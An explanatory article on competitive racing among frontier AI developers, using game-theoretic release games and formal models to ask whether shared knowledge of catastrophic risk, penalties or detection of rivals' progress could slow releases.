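# Racing among AI developers, and whether shared knowledge of risk changes what they release

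## The race to release and the idea that shared knowledge could slow it

Frontier developers, the best known of which are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They compete for customers, investors and staff, largely by releasing stronger models. Many of the people who run them also say that the models could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses them or people lose control of them. This concern has led to a popular proposal that developers could all slow down together if each understood the danger and knew that its rivals did too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July 2026 employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

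Whether the proposal could work depends on what developers gain by releasing early and what they believe about the danger and their rivals.

### What a developer decides, and what it gains by being early

Releasing a model means making it available outside the company. The company's own staff can start using it earlier, which is known as internal deployment. A developer must decide when to release the model, who gets it (a few trusted organisations, paying customers, or anyone who wants to download it) and how much to test it first. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates before deployment how likely and how severe the harm might be from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks and from loss of control. It draws on evaluations of the model, internal and external experts, and experience with models already in use.

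Such estimates leave much room for discretion. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company also acknowledged new models could develop too quickly to leave enough time for evaluation.

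The reward for releasing early is mostly commercial. Anthropic's draft prospectus attributed its customer usage, and therefore its revenue, to new models, and described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Wang and Soni add that valuations in the industry can change with each release. A developer that slows down may lose customers to a competitor's more capable model (Fortune, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz links a slower third quarter at Anthropic, when revenue still grew 45% in three months, to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals' models. That is one quarter at one company, and he mentions other possible causes, including the season.

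Strong models also help developers build their successors. A developer can get this benefit by using a model internally without releasing it, so withholding a release is more likely to lose customers than to slow research.

It is hard to measure how much a developer loses by delaying a release. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate is Amodei's own, and the quotation comes from *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, a newsletter hostile to Anthropic. In November, when Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, Amodei again wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that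 morning, according to Tech Trenches, though index funds had to buy the stock the same day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

### Race dynamics and the hazard externality

Race dynamics occur when each developer moves faster or tests less because it expects its rivals to do so. For example, two newspaper editors with the same story may each want to call one more source, but both print tonight because each expects the other to. That expectation is enough to make them print early, even if neither is reckless.

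Externalities add to this pressure. Economists speak of an externality when part of the harm from a choice falls on people other than the one who makes it. A man who burns leaves in his garden during a dry summer tidies the garden but puts the whole street at risk of fire. He will take some care because his own house could burn, but less than he would if he owned every house in the street. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It uses the term hazard externality for the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others, and that the developer therefore ignores. A developer thus has a selfish reason for caution, but a weaker one than the danger warrants.

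### The release game

A numerical example combines the two forces. Two developers each have a new model nearly ready. Each chooses either to hold until testing is complete or to release early, without seeing the other's choice. If both hold, each gets a payoff of 6, in arbitrary units. If one releases early while the other holds, the early one gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both release early, each gets 5.

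Now add the danger. Each early release creates a probability q of a catastrophe that costs each developer 100, so every percentage point of q takes 1 unit from both of them. If both release early, the two probabilities simply add up to 2q. (Two independent 5% chances really combine to 9.75%, not 10%, but the difference is too small to matter here.) One developer's expected results are then:

| | Rival holds | Rival releases early |
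|---|---|---|
| Hold | 6 | −100q |
| Release early | 9 − 100q | 5 − 200q |

Suppose the rival holds. Releasing early pays better if 9 − 100q is more than 6, which means q below 3%. Suppose instead that the rival releases early. Releasing too pays better if 5 − 200q is more than −100q, which means q below 5%. These two cut-offs divide the game into three regions, and one value of q from each shows how they differ:

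| q | Both hold | Release alone | Hold while rival releases | Both release | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 8 | −1 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4% | 6 | 5 | −4 | −3 | Assurance game |
| 6% | 6 | 3 | −6 | −7 | Holding is always best |

Below 3%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor separately offers each robber a deal under which confessing always shortens that robber's own sentence. Both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept silent. Similarly, at q = 1%, each developer releases early and gets 3, when both could have had 6. The encyclopedia entry adds that a player needs to know only its own payoffs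 to see that defecting pays. This matters a good deal for the proposal to slow down together, because learning what the rival knows, or even what it will do, doesn't change which choice is better for the player.

When q is between 3% and 5%, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to show restraint. The traditional example is two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Each prefers the stag, provided the other turns up. At q = 4%, two outcomes are stable. Both developers may hold and get 6 each, or both may release early and get −3 each. In the second case, neither will switch, because holding alone would bring −4.

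Holding is the better bet for a developer when it believes the chance that its rival will hold is above (5 − 100q)/2. This threshold falls as the danger, q, rises, from 75% when q is 3.5% to 50% when q is 4% and 25% when q is 4.5%.

Above 5%, holding is best whatever the rival does. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares this kind of case to eating sand, which the world avoids without a treaty because almost nobody who understands what sand is wants to eat it. She argues that if AI were that dangerous to the people building it, good information might be all the coordination they need.

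Grace also worked through an earlier game of this type. A player loses 1 unit by building AI, a lone builder who survives takes 10 from the other player, and everyone loses 10 in a disaster. With a 50% chance of disaster, each player wants to do whatever the other does. Under her payoffs, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the chance of disaster reaches 45%, and players switch to never building at 90%. All these thresholds, like the 3% and 5% figures, follow from numbers picked for illustration, and the gap between the two sets shows why none should be taken as an estimate.

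The pattern itself is more robust, since it also appears in the much richer model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. At low hazard, the simple strategy of always racing is an equilibrium and the strategy of pacing (slowing down so that safety can keep up) is not. At intermediate hazard both are equilibria, and at high hazard only pacing is.

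Deterrence in the release game depends on the assumption that each release adds its own q. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that a catastrophe which strikes everyone does not discourage racing at all, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. The release game shows the same effect if the first early release creates the whole danger and the second adds nothing. A developer whose rival has released then gets −100q for holding and 5 − 100q for releasing, so releasing is better by 5 at any q. The region above 5% disappears, and everything above 3% stays an assurance game. Which version fits better depends on the danger. The risks add up if each poorly tested model is one more system that might escape control, but a second release makes little difference if the first already gives criminals the tool they wanted.

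### What each developer believes

Nobody can measure the true q directly, so developers act on the q they believe. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* about states, which choose between racing and a moratorium based on the cost they perceive. Suppose the true q is 8% but both developers believe it is 2%. Each releases early expecting a result of 1, when the real expected result is −11.

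The two developers may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 2%, it will release early whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the risk at 4% and knows this will release early too, so one sceptic is enough to end restraint in the middle region. A rival that puts it at 6% will still hold back and will lose the market.

Both developers may put the risk at 4% and still release early, because each thinks the other is a sceptic and neither knows that they agree. Philosophers and game theorists distinguish between mutual knowledge and common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it, though they may not know that the others do. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor is going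 to be late. Every student has heard, but each may think that only she has. When one student says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but now they all know that everyone knows.

Information can therefore help in two ways. It can raise developers' estimates of q past 3% or 5%, or, when those estimates are between the two thresholds, it can persuade each developer that the other will hold back. Below 3%, only raising the estimates helps. Between the thresholds, common knowledge of the danger does not determine which outcome occurs, since both remain stable when everyone agrees that q is 4%. The developers also need a reason to expect restraint from each other.

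Commentators usually place real developers in the lowest region, where racing is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term in its headline, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the dilemma as a central tenet of those who favour racing, then disputes it. People in the industry describe something that sounds more like an assurance game. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as refusing to pace the frontier alone but supporting doing so across the industry. A 2026 report summarised by Fudan University proposes a pause on similar terms, with laboratories in several countries stopping together under verification, because one that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

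But "we will if they will" also fits a prisoner's dilemma, because each player there prefers mutual restraint to mutual release and would gladly sign a binding agreement to get it. Developers would behave differently in the two games only when they are confident that their rivals are holding back and know that nobody would punish them for releasing. Outsiders seldom get to observe a developer in that situation.

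### Two routes from shared knowledge to slower release

People who hope that shared knowledge will slow the race have one of two routes in mind. In the first, developers restrain themselves. Evidence of danger raises each developer's estimate of q, and each learns that its rivals have reached the same conclusion. Holding then becomes the better choice, at least for a developer that expects the others to hold, and releases come later, after more testing, or to fewer people.

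Each link needs its own evidence. Public statements are a poor guide to belief, since a company can have reasons to sound alarmed (recruiting, for instance) or calm. Private forecasts and decisions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. To show that developers know what their rivals believe, one would need evidence of what they think of their rivals' warnings, which they may well dismiss as marketing. The link to incentives needs figures, on the same scale, for the danger developers believe in and what they would lose by delaying, because a developer can be sincerely frightened at q = 2% and still expect to gain more by releasing early.

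Evidence of a change in conduct would come from comparing a company's release dates and testing periods with what it would otherwise have done. Belief is not sufficient evidence, because, as Grace remarks, people are often intellectually convinced of the danger without having integrated it into their behaviour. A company's account of itself is not sufficient either. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this and replies that the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but not always.

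The other route is for policymakers to come to share the belief and change the rules. This does not require developers to believe anything about q. In the prisoner's dilemma at q = 1%, releasing early gains a developer 2 if its rival holds and 4 if its rival releases. A penalty of 3 for early release turns this into an assurance game. A penalty of 6 makes holding the best choice whatever the rival does, even for a developer that believes there is no danger.

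The difficulty then lies with policymakers. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, citing what Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had revealed about cybersecurity. Testing whether legislators agree means measuring their beliefs before and after a warning, preferably against a group that received none. Votes and legal texts are then needed to show that the belief led to a rule and that the rule covers early release. A penalty changes incentives only if someone can detect a skipped test and will impose the fine. A national rule may also leave foreign rivals free to release early, so the release records of companies outside its reach matter too.

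## Models in which a developer trades safety for speed

The release game lets developers only hold or release early, and it treats both as equally capable. Real developers choose how much testing to skip, and their chances of winning the race also depend on how capable they and their rivals are. Several formal models include both features. They matter for the proposal that developers slow down together because, in some of them, better-informed developers take more risks.

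### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

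The winner switches on its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so their safety levels don't affect the risk of disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

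The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution gains a team 1 point. If µ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by about 3 points on average, so recklessness seldom changes the winner. If µ is 0.5, recklessness matters more than skill.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, each team's choice is the best reply to the others' choices. An example with two teams shows how the results differ. In it, e = 1, µ = 2, team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B has 1.0.

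In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper compares this to AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, or d/2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which here is s, so the gain is s × d/2. The loss is the extra danger d in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, or d/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = 1, so both teams take full precautions, A wins, and its AI is safe. With other numbers, the teams choose s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is lower.

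If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability, so A chooses 0.7 and B chooses 0.5. A wins by 0.7 to 0.5, with a 30% chance of disaster. Weaker teams choose less safety because the extra danger counts against them only when they win, which they don't expect to do often.

In the final case, both teams know both capabilities. If A again chose a safety level of 0.7, B could beat it by choosing one just under 0.3. B would then have nearly a 30% chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. A therefore has to lower its safety to 0.4, where B could overtake it only by abandoning every precaution. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

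### When knowing more about rivals raises the danger

In other pairings knowledge of the rival helps. If A's lead were 1 point or more, it could take full precautions and still win. What matters is the average over all possible capabilities, which the paper's formulas give for two teams as follows:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
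|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing only their own capability is sometimes safer than knowing everyone's, depending on enmity and µ. In the row with µ = 4, when both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if its rival is within 1 point, which happens in 44% of races. When capabilities are private, only teams below 2 points cut corners, so the winner cuts corners only if both teams are that weak, which happens in 25% of races. At low enmity and low µ, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

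In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, so a tiny lead is as good as a large one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck also plays a part. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead in score raises a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and about 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

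More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer to publish capabilities. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because the benefit of persuading states that are far behind to stop cutting corners outweighs the harm of alarming those that are close. Knowing nothing about capabilities is still at least as safe as knowing one's own. The 2013 warning about information is therefore a special case, though perhaps an important one, since Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the technology matures. They also acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

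The paper's historical examples illustrate its argument but are a weak test of it, since each combination of gap and secrecy has only one case. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The paper argues that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But the Americans were acting on a wrong estimate of Soviet strength, which is a different problem from having no estimate.

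Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser can endanger everyone, as a second AI developer could by releasing its own poorly tested model. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know about each other, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and so takes less care.

### Information about the danger

The finding that information can be harmful is about information on which team is ahead. In both models, the teams already know the exact danger, so a team that chooses s = 0.7 knows that it accepts a 30% chance of disaster. The finding therefore does not cover proposals for developers to share what they know about AI risk.

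A small change to the 2013 model shows how beliefs about risk affect precautions. Suppose an AI built without precautions causes a disaster with probability D, and precautions reduce this to D × (1 − s). Two teams compete without knowing their own or each other's capability, with e = 1 and µ = 1. If D is 100% and both teams know it, each chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If D is 100% but both believe it is 50%, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain, because teams in this model take precautions only when they believe D is above two-thirds. Correcting the mistaken belief therefore halves the chance of disaster, but the teams still race.

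Developers may also learn about the danger by watching each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or spend a period testing it. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and because the two systems are similar, the rival also learns something about its own. If tests are unreliable, a firm may wait for its rival to take the risk first, and the firms may then deploy early less often than would maximize their combined profits. If tests are good and being first is valuable, both may rush out systems they would have held back if they had decided jointly. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms move from rushing to waiting, and finally to a point where neither would deploy early even under joint control. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and stop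 further harm, but learning from a rival's mistake is worth much less if the mistake is irreversible.

It can be hard for a developer to share information about a model's dangers without revealing how strong the model is. When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview had revealed about cybersecurity, rivals learned about both. A rival that learned it was close behind might have become more worried and more eager to catch up. Sharing safety test results without showing how well a model performs would avoid some of this, but evidence that a model can do something dangerous is usually also evidence of impressive ability.

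### More competitors

Adding teams to the 2013 model usually raises the chance of disaster. With e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% when no team knows any capability, from 33% to 67% when each team knows only its own, and from 42% to 67% when every team knows all of them. Adding teams can lower the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak among five teams than among two. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

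*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

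The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm. Firms race even above that number. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This result challenges the idea that belief in the danger leads to restraint, because these firms race even though they know the expected value is negative. It could also explain, without assuming hypocrisy, why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building it.

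The critical number also affects policy on computing power and other resources. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they use some of the extra resources for safety. Restricting resources could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

One of the three economists, Polborn, had earlier reached nearly the opposite result about how the number of competitors affects safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player chooses how much to restrain its technology. The least restrained player alone determines the risk of catastrophe, so anyone more careful falls behind without reducing that risk. All players therefore end up at the same level of restraint, and the preferences of the most reckless player determine how safe that level can be. A single developer would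 be more careful than two rivals, but five rivals would also be more careful than two, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins when there are many competitors.

In this model, even a small prize can create a high risk of catastrophe if the contest is decisive. If the gain from winning is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, Polborn's formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players and 32% with five in his example of a highly decisive contest. Those figures are for the best equilibrium, and there is always another in which everyone abandons restraint. If the contest is a tenth as decisive, the figure for two players falls to about 7%.

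The models differ on how the number of developers affects safety because they describe different dangers. In Polborn's model, an extra player adds no danger of its own unless it is more reckless than everyone else, and it doesn't reduce anyone's resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among firms, so each firm gets less when there are more of them. A merger of two frontier developers would look helpful in their model but harmful in Polborn's, unless it left only one developer.

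### How far racing departs from a common rule

These models explain why developers might race but don't estimate how much faster they would go than if they coordinated. Gan tries to calculate that difference. In Gan's model, three developers each devote 5% of their computing power, or compute, to safety research and divide the rest between customers and capability research. Each developer picks a share for capability research and keeps it throughout the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the developers can't respond to their rivals during that period.

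A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three companies. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it. Delay helps because safety knowledge accumulates, and a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Delay also means that developers spend longer with dangerous models at each stage, but in the main case the benefit outweighs this drawback.

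In Gan's model, three racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their combined value would cut the research share to 0.06%. The companies would then finish in 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. Research would continue even at that share because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which makes it nearly 3,000 times as large by month 69. If the rule could delay completion by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

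The three developers in Gan's model race although all of them know the odds. In the release game, holding is best once each early release carries a risk above 5%. The results differ largely because the payoffs do. In the release game, a developer loses 100 in a catastrophe, far more than it could gain by winning. In Gan's model, it loses only the value of its own company. An executive who also expected to die in the catastrophe would presumably be more careful.

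Gan gives two reasons the developers go so fast. They are competing for the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates (the hazard externality). Under the common rule, the industry accepts another month of delay if this lowers the total hazard, meaning the monthly risk added up over the whole period, by at least 0.25 percentage points. This threshold is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving money later. A racing developer that finishes a month sooner avoids the same 0.25-point cost and gains another 2.5 points from better odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75. Because it counts only a third of the hazard, it accepts the delay only if total hazard falls by at least three times that total, or about 8.3 points.

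| Forces at work | Fall in hazard needed to accept a month's delay (points) | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest from the full race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers first had to count all the danger they create, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would close only the last 39% of the gap. The order matters because ignoring two-thirds of the danger triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize, so the two effects multiply. Gan's average for the contest's share over the two orders, 65%, is a reasonable summary but doesn't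 correspond to any policy. A government limited to one policy would close 91% of the gap by abolishing the prize, or 61% by making developers pay for all the danger they create.

Both forces would also disappear if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance all of them equally, so each would weigh the whole danger against its own gain and slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing findings is different from telling rivals how capable one is, which can make a close race worse. It requires more openness than any commercial developer is likely to accept. Gan notes that delayed publication would restore part of the contest, and that foreign rivals could use the findings too.

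### One developer's restraint

If only one of Gan's three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of the improvement comes from removing that developer's third of the hazard, which would lower the chance to about 61% if its rivals stayed at 50%. The rivals cut their own shares only to 35%, which accounts for the other 4 points.

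In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But in Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than three times the value each company has anyway. If it is less, they speed up. Gan's main case has a ratio of exactly three, so the slight help from rivals in that case shouldn't be taken as typical.

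A voluntary pledge by all three to keep to the common pace would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. In Gan's model, the White House's September 2026 accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments by six AI and chip companies, doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

### Assumptions and failures of the calibration

Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by a group of AI forecasters. He used its judgement that strict safety regulation would cut the risk to 40% to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. He also assumed the 50% research share, the growth of compute and the size of the prize relative to the companies' value. The 69 months are a result that depends on the assumed length and danger of a full-speed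 race, the effectiveness of safety research and the growth of compute, but not on the prize or the 50% share.

Gan had no data on how strongly the AI market rewards arriving early, so he chose the contest strength that would make developers devote 50% of compute to research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that share discounting and the hazard externality can't explain. The resulting value isn't absurd: a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. But the calculation can't distinguish a developer responding to this contest from one that overrates the prize or races out of pride.

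The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. The danger is concentrated in so few months that hurrying greatly reduces exposure to it. With a nine-month period, a developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better by going either almost as slowly as possible or as fast as possible. If Gan instead keeps the strength of the contest from the main case, developers put 95% of compute into research, the most the model allows.

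The contest also explains less of the gap when the danger is low. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, its average share falls from 65% to 44%. Below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough by themselves to push developers past the 50% share, so the contest explains none of the gap. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed race, and the same researchers might give a higher figure for one.

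## Models in which a catastrophe would strike every developer

A catastrophe from AI could destroy a careful developer along with a careless one. Models disagree about whether developers race less the more they fear such a catastrophe. They do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Both results follow from their assumptions, so which result applies to AI developers depends on which assumptions fit them.

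### Racing, pacing and the safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A developer's capability is the total of its past progress, and the higher of the two capabilities is the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the frontier is above the threshold. The chance of disaster per year, called the hazard, then stays the same or grows as the frontier pulls further ahead. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because existing models remain dangerous until the threshold catches up.

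A developer's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. If a disaster happens, both developers lose all future profits and nothing else, as in Gan's model of three racing companies.

An example with parameter values from one of the paper's illustrations shows how this works. The model has no fixed unit of time, and treating one unit as ten years gives familiar rates. Racing then adds 20% a year to a developer's own profit and takes 10% a year off its rival's. Safety advances half as fast as a racing developer, so a developer that paces (keeps level with the safety threshold) has half these effects. A developer's profit grows each year as follows:

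| | Rival races | Rival paces |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10% | 15% |
| Pace | 0% | 5% |

Suppose both developers start on the threshold and discount future profits at 30% a year. If both pace, there is no danger, and each company is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4, times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster, but a disaster with a constant hazard of h a year could end them, so each company is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + h) times its current annual profit. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when h is 5% or more.

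The cutoff is higher for a developer that slows down alone. When both developers slow down, each gives up 5 points of profit growth. A developer that slows down while its rival races gives up 10 points, so slowing down is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of at least 10% a year. If α is the growth a developer gets from its own racing and β is the growth it loses to its rival's, the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) for slowing down together and (1 − g)α for slowing down alone.

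| Hazard per year | Company's value if both pace | Company's value if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.00 | 4.35 | Only racing |
| 9% | 4.00 | 3.45 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 4.00 | 3.13 | Only pacing |

The strategies in the last column cover every situation, including those in which one developer is ahead. Under the racing strategy, both developers always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, when the developers are level, they race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. When one developer is behind, it races to draw level, and the leader decides when to stop and wait.

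At a hazard of 9%, a leader's decision depends on what it expects the follower to do. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold, one year of full-speed progress ahead of the follower. If the leader paces, the follower catches up after two years. If the follower then paces too, the leader's company is worth 3.70 years of current profit. If the follower keeps racing, the leader's company is worth 3.40, slightly less than the 3.45 it would have been worth if the leader had raced from the start.

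At a hazard of 3%, both companies are worth more if they race together than if they pace together. This differs from the lowest region of the release game, where both would have preferred mutual restraint. Here developers see each other's progress immediately and can match it, so neither can gain much by cheating, and they race only because they prefer to. Reassuring each developer about its rival would therefore not lead them to pace. They would do so only if they believed the danger was greater.

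Developers may still race when the hazard is high if AI is already too far ahead of safety. At a hazard of 9%, evenly matched developers prefer racing to a joint pause if safety would need more than about 15 months to catch up, because during the pause they would lose growth while their existing models stayed dangerous. This result is less encouraging for anyone who thinks AI is already well ahead of safety.

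### Hidden progress

Developers often use new models internally before rivals know what those models can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the capability is hidden from the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. This is a simplification, because a model in internal use can speed up research and might escape control.

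Two developers can sustain joint pacing by each threatening to race if it discovers that the other has sped up. A lag in detection weakens this threat, because a developer that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. The rival can't close the gap afterwards because both then race at the same speed.

In the example, joint pacing can survive a lag of up to about six years if the hazard is 9%, two years if it is 7%, and ten months if it is 6%. It can survive any lag if the hazard is above 10%, and none if it is below 5%. A stronger belief in the danger therefore also lets developers tolerate more secrecy. If every rate in the example, including the hazard, were ten times higher, these lags would be a tenth as long.

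Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a developer's systems similar to that of an employee. In their model, seeing a rival's progress lets a developer reward restraint and punish cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does next.

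The speed of detection also matters in a companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where developers can stop but never restart. Only new development is dangerous in this model, so if both developers stop, the danger ends and they keep the profits from what they have built. Once the hazard is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. If each immediately sees the other stop, and both are sure that the other is rational, they can't race forever, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too. But if developers are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever can again be an equilibrium.

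The same model shows that faster detection can make cooperation harder when trust is low. In one of its examples, a developer gets 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. Suppose each developer thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. That small chance can be enough because racing is so much worse than a joint stop. The outcome depends on how long it takes, on average, to detect that a rival has stopped:

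- If detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time, stopping together immediately is an equilibrium, though so is racing forever.
- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, both race forever. Each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so neither does.
- If it takes less than about 0.6 units, it pays to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

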